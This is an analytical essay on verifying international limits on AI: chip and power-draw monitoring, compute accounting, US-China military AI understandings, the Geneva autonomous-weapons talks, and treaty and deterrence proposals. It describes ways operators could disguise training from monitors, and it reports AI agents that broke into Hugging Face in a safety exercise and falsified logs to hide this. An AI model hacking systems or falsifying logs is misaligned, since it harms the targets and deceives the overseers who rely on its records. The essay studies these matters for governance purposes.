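More ambitious designs would have the chip certify exactly what it ran. Baker and colleagues think these designs could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. Some versions are already common because they protect customers from hackers. But governments would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which is difficult when one side's companies design most of the best chips. Governments might also have to replace chips that are not secure enough.

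Another option is to put a separate guard processor beside each AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests first verifying a simple claim, the number of FLOP that went into a model. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) covers the protective casing, which could show signs of tampering or disable the chip when someone opens it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten still described the solutions in this area as unfinished.

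### Clamps and power meters

Inspectors who measure a chip's power draw with their own sensor don't have to trust the operator's software to report what the chip is doing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained 17 language models, ran them, and did 25 other types of work. Training is recognisable because the chip regularly pauses its heavier calculations to update the model's weights, which briefly lowers its power draw.

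A classifier could use the recordings to tell training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy. Gargiulo and Kulp then tried to disguise training in four ways. The classifier caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, even when it hadn't been trained on examples of that disguise. It caught the hardest one between 48% and 88% of the time. Adding a rule that checked for the weight update raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

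Those results depend on anticipating what a cheat might do. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded the chip doing only its declared work, then flagged anything that looked different. The monitor caught at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training. When hidden training started and stopped during declared work, it found all 188 episodes, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

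The method depends heavily on the first recording. Accidentally leaving out some declared work may cause constant alarms, which alert the inspector to the error. But if the operator corrupts the recording, the monitor can miss hidden training without any warning. Kimpson used one chip and a small model, and did not test an operator who kept adjusting the disguise to avoid detection.

A single meter on a large data centre's incoming power supply would be a more practical way to detect AI training than probes on every chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the rhythm in power use that training creates as thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, about once a second. Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The strongest disguise hid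 training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method detected at least 87% of runs disguised this way.

In small training experiments, that disguise required 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result. If this also applied to large runs, a laboratory would need about 56,000 to 106,000 chips instead of 29,000 to finish in the same time, which would make the site easier to find. But Kimpson and colleagues used simulated power data, not measurements from a real data centre. Other equipment that runs in a similar cycle could also trigger false alarms.

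### How much computing took place

To enforce a ceiling on FLOP, an inspector must measure how much training took place, not just detect it. Electricity use is a poor measure because the energy per operation depends on the numbers involved, their format and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested how much work an operator could hide from a power meter on Nvidia A100 chips. They found that even with a perfect meter, an operator could hide at least 41% of a machine's capacity. In the worst case, an inspector could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the declared capacity, a figure that can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format. This upper limit fell to 5.9% if the inspector could also re-run the declared work under known conditions and the operator accepted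 further restrictions. They add that the tamper-resistant readings needed for monitoring from inside the chip do not yet exist.

Re-running work is central to compute accounting. The operator keeps a record of what each chip did. Inspectors choose some of these records at random, repeat the work on computers that both sides trust, and check that the results match. They then add up the hours the confirmed work should have taken and see whether enough hours remain for a forbidden run.

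Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, which provide 240 million chip-hours in 100 days. The 10^26 FLOP run takes 69 million of them. If inspectors can account for 95% of the hours, the remaining 12 million are far too few for that run. But they are enough for 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the same capability would require after two years if algorithms became three times as efficient each year. Inspectors would then have to account for about 97% of the hours, or more than 99% if efficiency had improved sixfold each year.

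Inspectors can repeat a random sample of the recorded work instead of all of it. If an operator falsifies a fraction p of its records and inspectors check k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of finding one, however many records there are.

Re-running has two main weaknesses. It requires computers that both governments trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order", because each government would hand its companies' most valuable code and data to a site that the other had helped to secure. It can also miss false records designed to pass a partial check, and researchers need better ways to detect them.

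### Confirming a workload without seeing its contents

Inspectors want to know the type or size of a workload, while operators want to protect their models, data and code. A method that satisfied both would ease the trade-off between transparency and security that has blocked other agreements.

Researchers can identify the type of work in the laboratory without reading its contents. The power readings in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests contain no text or model weights. Physical signals can still expose secrets, however, and Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies that used them to recover the design and weights of models. Inspectors can reduce this risk by recording less detail. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier worked almost as well after they cut the sampling rate 256-fold, and the data-centre meter needs only two readings a second.

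Methods that confirm exactly what ran, and therefore how large it was, are less advanced. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, have designed a gateway for all the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. It relies on hashes, short digital fingerprints. The same data always gives the same hash, but nobody can work out the data from the hash. A check would go as follows:

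1. The gateway computes a hash of all the data entering or leaving the data centre.
2. The inspector receives the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
3. Later, the inspector picks some hashes and asks for the data behind them.
4. The operator sends this data to a secure facility, which confirms that it matches the hashes and re-runs the work.
5. The inspector learns whether the work complied with the rules but never sees the data.

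The operator cannot replace the data afterwards, because a different file would give a different hash. Passive glass splitters copy the light signals in the cables, so each side can check what the other's equipment is sending without having to trust a processor that the other controls.

Cankaya and colleagues have specified the gateway but not built it. They estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. The gateway would not prevent a hidden training run inside the data centre, though it would make the finished model hard to get out. Inspectors would still have to make sure that no other cable or radio link left the building. The secure facility for re-running the work is a separate, unfinished project.

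### Insiders and spies

A large secret project needs many people, and any of them might talk. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff could help detect violations at declared and hidden sites. But they think nobody knows how well these methods would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

If each insider independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, a project known to 100 people would have a 63% chance of exposure, and one known to 20 people would have an 18% chance. Real insiders don't act independently, because a government that punishes one whistleblower will discourage the rest. A military programme can also select people who are unlikely to speak. Baker and colleagues therefore consider how to protect whistleblowers from their own governments, and they warn that interviews with lie detectors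 could be abused.

National intelligence agencies could look for violations without the other side's permission, by intercepting messages, recruiting sources and breaking into computer networks. But a government that learns of a violation this way may not be able to prove it to others without exposing its source, and the accused country can say the evidence was invented. Detection can also take years. The scientist who revealed the Soviet biological weapons programme defected 17 years after the treaty banning such weapons opened for signature.

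These human methods are probably weakest against small, well-guarded projects. If better algorithms mean that a dangerous model needs fewer chips, fewer people may also have to know about it.

### Data centres that belong to the military

Armed forces would be the least willing to admit inspectors. European AI laws already exempt military activity, and governments might well ask for a similar exemption in an international agreement, so that it covered only civilian compute. That would make the agreement ineffective, because a government could move a forbidden training run to a military site without breaking the rules, even if inspectors monitored every commercial data centre perfectly.

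Cost would not prevent this. Even at $100,000 per installed chip, a deliberately high guess, 29,000 chips would cost $2.9 billion. The Pentagon has asked for about 16 times that amount, $46 billion, for government-owned AI infrastructure.

Militaries can also avoid oversight by cloud providers, which can check what their customers do, much as banks check for money laundering. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that no such intermediary exists when an organisation runs AI on its own premises, as a military can.

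An agreement could cover defence compute but allow only less intrusive inspections. A meter on the incoming power cable could show whether a base was running a large training job without inspectors entering the building. Nuclear inspectors accepted a similar compromise when they counted warheads under soft covers. But the meter would also reveal when the site was unusually busy, and a sudden rise in power use might give away preparations for an attack.

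Alternatively, each side could keep a limited number of exempt chips. With 5,000 chips, a military would need about 580 days for the 10^26-operation training run. After two years in which training efficiency tripled annually, the same chips could reach that capability in about 64 days. The allowance would therefore have to shrink, and armed forces would have to give up chips as each one became more useful.

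Secret military data centres would be harder to deal with than exempt ones, because inspectors would have to find them first. Each government would also need to be confident that the other was enforcing the limits on its own military and companies. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would check this. Researchers from both countries have started to work on the problem together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) draws on past cooperation to examine what the two governments might be able to verify.

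Even if a ceiling applied to every military site, much military AI would fall below it, including the small models that guide attack drones. Baker and colleagues note that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military tasks.

### Why limits on use are harder to check

Suppose two countries promise that a human will approve every strike. In a targeting system, approval is a software step. Engineers could remove it with an update, or change a setting so that the system strikes unless someone objects within five seconds. The chips, the weapons and probably the power draw would stay the same, so neither a satellite nor a power meter would reveal the change. The military could restore the approval step before an inspector arrived.

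An inspector could ask for a demonstration, but it would show only how the demonstrated version works. Records might help a little more. In principle, a military could log each approval of a strike, send its rival a cryptographic hash of the log, and open the log to an investigator after a disputed strike. The investigator could use the hash to check that nobody had altered the log since the hash was sent, but not that the entries were true or that the officer had thought about the target before approving the strike. Few armed forces would want to open such a log during a war, because it would reveal what they had attacked and how quickly they could do it.

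Baker and colleagues suggest that devices on network cables and features built into chips might make it possible to monitor even small-scale uses of a frontier model. But for this to work in wartime, a military would have to leave a rival's monitoring equipment connected to its own targeting system. A small model running inside a drone would bypass that equipment.

Inspectors would also have much less time to catch a military switching off human approval for strikes than to catch one breaking a 10^26 FLOP ceiling. Breaking the ceiling would occupy 29,000 chips for 100 days, and a single detection in that time could expose it. A military could switch off human approval for just one night. Its rival might notice that the strikes came too quickly for anyone to have considered each target, but only after they had taken place.

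## What the major powers have agreed so far

Of the possible limits on AI, the United States and China have been most willing to accept limits on how armies use it, which are also the hardest to check. The two governments agreed in 2024 and again in 2026 that people should stay in charge of certain military decisions. They have also set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. Russia has joined none of these arrangements.

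### Human control of nuclear weapons

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House, as quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. China's official summary of the meeting made the same point. The promise is not legally binding, and the two governments arranged no way to check it.

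The commitment also required little change from either government, since neither had shown any wish to let software launch nuclear missiles. The United States, Britain and France had already promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of such decisions. But China had long resisted talks on nuclear arms, so any joint commitment on the subject was unusual.

The promise between the United States and China covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information behind that decision. Both countries could use AI for early warning, or to suggest nuclear targets, without breaking it. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistakenly reported that five American missiles were approaching. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. An officer might find it harder to overrule an AI system that gave a confident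 warning and a plausible explanation.

### "No major military operation" without a human

Trump and Xi appear to have extended the idea to ordinary warfare when they met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day, Bessent gave CNBC two versions of their understanding, both quoted by The Straits Times. One was that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and the other was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

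Suppose an officer orders 500 drones to destroy an enemy's air defences, and each drone then picks its own targets. The officer has complied with the narrower version, because a human launched the operation. Under the broader version, each drone's choice of target is also a military decision, and a person should be involved in it. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons already requires about as much as the narrower version would.

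Both versions come from Bessent, who was with Trump at the start of the meeting and so was well placed to know what the leaders said. But VOA reports that none of the written statements that followed the talks includes the understanding, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the United States had still not published its own account on November 20.

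China's state news agency gives a different account. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It attributes this to Xi alone and does not mention military operations. On his visit to Washington in September, Xi had already called for AI to stay "under human control", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

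Xi's phrase is broader than Bessent's because it could also cover a civilian model that its developer can no longer shut down. Bessent may have turned a general remark into a military commitment because he wanted an achievement to report. Beijing may equally have made a military promise that it preferred not to publish. The public evidence doesn't show which happened. In 2024, by contrast, both governments published the same commitment, which is much better evidence of an agreement than one minister's interview.

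An informal understanding can still change what armed forces do. In 1991, George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each announced that they would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, though no treaty required it and no inspectors would check. They publicly specified which kinds of weapon they meant, so each side knew what to expect of the other. Trump and Xi, however, have not explained what counts as a major operation.

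### The three-way summit

Vladimir Putin could have joined the understanding, because he met Trump and Xi in Shenzhen later the same day. It was the first time the three had met together. They issued a joint text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), which the White House also published. It has four points:

- reform of the United Nations
- production of refined petroleum
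- limits on the International Criminal Court
- nuclear risks

None of them mentions AI. On nuclear weapons, the three leaders repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing the risks. They could easily have added a sentence on human control of nuclear decisions, a principle two of the three governments had already accepted. The declaration doesn't show who, if anyone, objected.

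The nuclear dialogue faces a difficult start. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026), New START has expired, and China has little reason to accept limits while it has just over 600 warheads and the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each.

### The political declaration and the REAIM summits

In 2023, the United States sought international support for rules on military AI through its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It lists ten measures for armed forces, including legal reviews, senior oversight of the most consequential systems, training for operators, testing throughout a system's life, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not. The declaration is not legally binding, and each government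 judges its own compliance.

An early draft also called for human control over nuclear decisions, but the American government removed that clause before the final version came out in November 2023. A year later, Biden and Xi agreed to a similar commitment.

Most of the ten measures resembled existing Pentagon requirements, so the United States gave up little by agreeing to them. The declaration was probably more useful to smaller armed forces that had no policy of their own. It offers little protection against a change in US policy, and Hegseth now lists testing among the possible "blockers" that officials should remove.

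In 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Each summit has produced a voluntary text, but the two leading AI powers have stopped endorsing these texts, one after the other.

| Summit | States that backed the text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | about 60 | yes | yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | about 60 | yes | no |
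| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 attending | no | no |

Russia has backed none of the three texts. The Spanish text set out 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and thorough testing. It included a request for governments to share information about how they oversee military AI, but only where this was consistent with their national security. Its signatories included Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine.

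At the summit, Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, called the problem a prisoner's dilemma, because governments want responsible limits but don't want to restrain themselves more than their adversaries do. That explains why a government might refuse a strict treaty, but it is a less convincing reason to refuse 20 voluntary principles, which a state could ignore as soon as a rival did. The American refusal fits better with the Trump administration's general dislike of international rules for AI, which it has expressed even where the rules wouldn't disadvantage it.

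### Autonomous weapons: the Geneva conference

In the same week as the Shenzhen summit, from November 16 to the early hours of November 21, 2026, diplomats met in Geneva to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty under which states have banned or restricted weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. They discussed a limit on autonomous weapons, which had been a subject of talks under the treaty for more than a decade.

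The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a new rule. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reported that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The 100 would have won a majority vote, but because the convention requires consensus, they had to settle for what the three opponents would accept.

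States settled for a two-year mandate under which a group of government experts will develop an "instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend whether to make it a binding protocol, according to Anews. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. But his disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding agreement was "still open".

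Her optimism has some basis, because the experts can now work on a text, and governments may find it harder to object to a detailed draft in general terms. But the consensus rule will still apply when the experts finish, so the extra two years can lead to a binding protocol only if all three opponents change their minds or agree not to block it.

Delay also carries risks. Mother Jones reported that Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, warned that individuals and criminal groups can already buy or build autonomous weapons. A treaty between states would not stop criminals from building such weapons at home, though it might make factory-made ones harder to obtain.

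### Does existing law already cover autonomous weapons?

The United States has long argued in these talks that existing law is enough, and it prefers voluntary good practices. Whatever weapon they use, commanders must distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, and take precautions to reduce civilian harm. A commander who releases a drone that cannot tell a soldier from a farmer is therefore breaking the law. American officials add that autonomy can make weapons more precise, so a badly drafted ban might increase civilian deaths.

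The Red Cross accepts that existing law applies but thinks it leaves too much unclear. It argues that the law requires people to judge each attack in its circumstances, which a commander cannot do without being able to predict what a weapon will strike, and when. Governments also disagree about how much human control the law requires, and they are unlikely to settle this by each interpreting the law for themselves. The Red Cross therefore wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. After the conference, it said that it "regrets" the failure to agree on an immediate mandate to negotiate such a treaty.

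The history of the convention supports the Red Cross, because it shows that existing law is no obstacle to a new rule. States banned blinding lasers in 1995 even though the laws of war already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. The United States, Russia and China all joined that ban. But blinding lasers had little military value, whereas Russia and Ukraine now depend heavily on drones and have a strong reason to make them more autonomous. The precedent therefore gives little reason to expect the same governments to accept a rule on autonomous weapons.

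A treaty has much more support at the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. In October 2026 the assembly's disarmament committee approved a nonbinding resolution that, according to the Red Cross, expressed the call of 163 states to negotiate an instrument. The United States voted for the assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 but against another in 2025, though support elsewhere has stayed high.

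These states could write a treaty without the opponents, as other governments did with anti-personnel landmines in 1997. That treaty made landmines less acceptable and most countries gave them up, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. Several European members, including Poland and Finland, decided to leave in 2025 because they feared Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the major military powers would have the same problem, because its members would give up a weapon that their most dangerous neighbours kept.

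### China's narrow definition

Neither Khaama Press nor Mother Jones lists China among the opponents in Geneva. China has presented itself as open to a binding agreement since 2018, when it supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on their development. In 2022 it proposed that states ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate the others. To count as unacceptable, a weapon would need all of these features:

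- It is lethal.
- It operates without human control from start to finish.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills indiscriminately.
- It can learn and extend its own abilities beyond what people expect.

Hardly any weapon meets this definition. A drone that hunts for targets by itself would escape the ban if its operator could switch it off. An army would have little use for a weapon it could not stop, so China could accept such a ban without giving up anything it was likely to want. China also abstained on the General Assembly's 2023 resolution.

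China's position may still help the talks, because China accepts that some autonomous weapons should be illegal, and negotiators could try to widen the definition of those weapons. But a ban on use that allowed development would also let China keep the option of building such weapons in case a rival did.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The delegations were badly matched, since the United States sent technical experts while China's team included political and foreign-policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. The channel lapsed after the change of US president, as Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* recounts.

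Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart talks on AI, and announced the details after Xi's visit to Washington in September. The two countries would "exchange views on risks and benefits" in a new Super Intelligence Dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. They would also use a separate channel for messages about AI incidents. Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

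VOA presented two break-ins by AI agents that summer as examples of what the channel might be for. In July, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

Trump and Xi had agreed to the dialogue two months before the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack cannot have started the diplomacy, but it may help explain why they added a channel for incidents. Just before the September summit, American officials proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), also cited the growing number of incidents as one reason the long gap in official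 talks was remarkable.

If an American company's AI agent escaped during a test and shut down a hospital in Shanghai, Chinese officials might take it for a deliberate attack and retaliate. A quick message from Washington could prevent that, but only if the company had noticed what its agent did and told the government, and the two countries had already agreed that such cases are serious enough to report. Chinese officials would also have to believe the explanation, even though a government that had attacked on purpose could give the same one.

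Late discovery is a particular difficulty. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack on Hugging Face began on July 11, but the company did not find until July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out. A diplomatic hotline would not have helped during those nine days, because the American government could not have told other governments what OpenAI did not yet know.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need rules requiring its large AI companies to report serious incidents. He also thought the channel would last only if the two sides could protect the sensitive information they exchanged. A full account of how an agent broke into a network would help anyone who wanted to do the same. The channel therefore faces a trade-off between transparency and security, as arms inspections have.

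The US and Chinese armed forces have separate arrangements for crises. CBS News reported that the governments agreed at the September summit to sign a memorandum on military crisis communication. Officers met in Washington on November 2 and 3 to discuss how to avoid misunderstandings, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026). These arrangements could help if, for example, an AI system caused a collision at sea, whether or not anyone classified it as an AI incident.

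### Did the November round take place?

It is unclear whether the two governments held the November exchange as planned. Shortly before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said that the dialogue had begun. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Xinhua's account of the leaders' meeting includes a call for more communication on AI but doesn't mention a session of the dialogue.

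The understanding on human involvement may have resulted from these contacts, since Bessent had named human judgment as a topic only days earlier. If so, the dialogue has produced one unwritten promise, and several experts had expected no more. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic aim was a conversation about how each country saw the risks.

On November 20 Trump went further, saying that super intelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi would create "some joint guardrails, the two of us". He did not say what the guardrails would cover or when the two countries would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

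### Do any of these agreements slow development?

Bessent said that the understanding on human involvement had "nothing to do with competition". He was referring only to that understanding, but one can test whether the same is true of the other agreements by seeing how close each comes to limiting development.

| Agreement | Legal force | Checks | Major powers outside it | Nearest thing to a development limit |
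|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political declaration, 2023 | Voluntary | None | China, Russia | Testing and senior oversight of military systems |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Political promise | None | Russia | "Prudent and responsible" development of military AI |
| REAIM principles, 2026 | Voluntary | None | United States, China, Russia | Testing of military systems |
| Dialogue and incident channel, 2026 | Political arrangement | None | Russia | Sharing methods for testing models before release |
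| Trump–Xi understanding, 2026 | Unwritten | None | Russia | None |
| Geneva mandate, 2026 | To be decided by 2028 | To be decided | None | Possible limits on developing some autonomous weapons |

Biden and Xi came closest to agreeing on restraint, though only in words. They affirmed human control of nuclear decisions and stressed the need to "develop AI technology in the military field in a prudent and responsible manner". But either government could double its spending on military AI and still describe its approach as prudent. The two leaders also set no limit on how large or capable a system could be, and they did not mention civilian laboratories.

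The Geneva talks could produce a treaty that limits the development of autonomous weapons as well as their use, because the Red Cross wants states to limit both. Such a treaty might stop a company from designing a drone that attacks people without supervision, but it would not stop a company from training a larger general-purpose model, even if an army later used it to plan attacks.

Testing before release could slow development if both governments required it and made companies wait for the results, but Bessent spoke only of exchanging best practices. Such an exchange might even lead a laboratory to release its models sooner, if it learned a faster way to test them.

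None of these agreements limits how fast anyone builds frontier models, and American officials have tried to keep it that way. After the September summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that Trump also repeated his slogan, "Whoever wins SI wins", at the news conference where he promised joint guardrails. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar quoted in the article, thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

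The agreements could still affect the race indirectly. If software must wait for a person to approve each attack, a faster model gives an army less of an advantage, and its government has slightly less reason to hurry. But both sides would have to expect the promise to hold during a war, which is unlikely with an unwritten understanding. The incident channel might have more effect. Governments that regularly learned about each other's accidents could come to believe that an uncontrolled AI system would endanger the winner as well as the loser, which would give them more reason to accept mutual restraint. There is no public evidence that either government has come to believe this.

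Trump's promise of "joint guardrails" is the only one vague enough to include a limit on AI development. He and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

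## Proposals to slow or deter the race

Trump has not said what his "joint guardrails" with Xi would limit. People outside government have proposed more specific plans of four main kinds: a treaty that caps the training of AI models, a threat to sabotage any country that tries to dominate through AI, tools for slowing development together, and an American lead that Washington would later trade for limits. The treaty would slow the race most, but neither the American nor the Chinese government has shown much interest in it.

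### A treaty that caps training

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has warned about superintelligence for many years. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote 15 articles under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop the advance of general-purpose AI. The halt could last decades, until researchers knew how to make superintelligence safe. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a moratorium that borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. MIRI's draft sets these limits:

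| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No need for approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Ban |

Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-V3.2 took about four times the compute the ceiling allows, and training GPT-5 about 66 times. Companies could keep selling their existing models and armies could keep using them, even for targeting, but nobody could train a successor with that much compute.

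A ceiling alone would not work for long. If training became three times as efficient each year, a run at the ceiling could match GPT-5's training in less than four years. The draft therefore also restricts the design of more efficient AI chips and research that would make general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that without this restriction, inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers. They think the restriction is feasible partly because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 researchers.

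Each country would have 120 days to register every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s and put it in a site that inspectors could monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so a smaller group of chips could not easily exceed the 10^24 ceiling.

The proposal by Scher and colleagues would not exempt armed forces. At sensitive sites, inspectors could rely more on automatic measurements, and foreigners would have less physical access. Scher and colleagues expect that some militaries and intelligence agencies will want no monitoring at all, and that other countries may think the special treatment is unfair. They leave the compromise to negotiators.

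### Who would enforce it

The United States and China would be the only initial members of the council that runs the treaty, and its decisions would need both their votes. Either country could therefore veto a surprise inspection of a suspected secret site on its own territory. Each would still have inspectors at the other's declared sites, and its own spies.

The draft agreement would let a country act alone if its spies found a secret data centre and the council could not agree on a response. The country would normally try sanctions and diplomacy first, and could then seize the chips, sabotage them through a cyberattack or bomb them. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the 2025 air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Countries would agree under the draft not to treat a justified attack as aggression,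 yet a US president could not count on China to honour that clause after an attack on a Chinese data centre.

Scher and colleagues reply that stating the threat openly makes it a better deterrent. They also think the two countries would have little reason to cheat if their leaders understood the danger, because a superintelligence that nobody can control would threaten its builder too. This is why they stress the risk of disaster, writing that many experts think there is around a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction.

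How much that figure should influence a government depends on how bad the government thinks a disaster would be. In the earlier game, racing alone is worth 5 and mutual restraint is worth 4. At a 10% risk of disaster, restraint is better if the government values a disaster below −5. At a 0.1% risk, it would have to value a disaster below −995. Two governments could therefore agree that extinction would be terrible and still disagree about the treaty, because one thinks extinction is a hundred times less likely than the other does.

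Secret sites are the main technical weakness. At the chip speed the draft assumes, 10,000 H100s would exceed its compute limit in a little over a day and could match GPT-5's training compute in about 11 weeks. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find a site of that size. Koopmanschap and Barten are less confident that they could find one a state was trying to hide.

MIRI's team accepts that under the treaty the United States would lose its lead and everyone would lose some useful AI, and that no government is yet willing to sign it. In the meantime, they suggest smaller steps, such as tracking chips, avoiding secret data centres and setting up AI hotlines between Washington and Beijing. The 2026 incident channel resembles these hotlines, though neither government has treated it as a step towards a halt.

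### Mutual assured AI malfunction

A country can sabotage a rival's AI project without any treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a strategy based on such sabotage, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is the Meta executive who wrote in November 2026 that he could hardly imagine people controlling a superintelligence.

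Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, set out the reasoning when they answered critics:

1. A country that alone had superintelligence could invent new weapons so quickly that even nuclear weapons might no longer deter it.
2. Its rivals could not trust a promise to use that power peacefully, and they would also be in danger if the country lost control of it.
3. The most plausible route to such dominance is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and build their own successors.
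4. Rivals would want to disable the project in time. They could start by secretly spoiling training runs and end by destroying data centres.
5. They would have the means, because frontier data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, most laboratories have weak security, and the supply of advanced chips is fragile.
6. A government that expects all this will hold back from a bid for dominance, or negotiate.

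Governments would have to tell each other what they would not tolerate and how their responses would escalate. They would keep data centres far from cities, avoid fortifying them in ways that look like preparation for a breakout, and let rivals see enough to judge what was happening inside. Cyber units and intelligence agencies would prepare the sabotage. Military projects would be targets as much as commercial ones, since the threat depends on what a project could do, not its owner.

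MAIM would limit much less than MIRI's treaty. It targets only bids for lasting dominance, and would leave companies free to compete on ordinary models and armies free to buy drones. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want the United States to stay competitive and to keep advanced chips from spreading. The race could therefore continue at full speed until somebody came close to a recursion.

### Red lines that nobody can see

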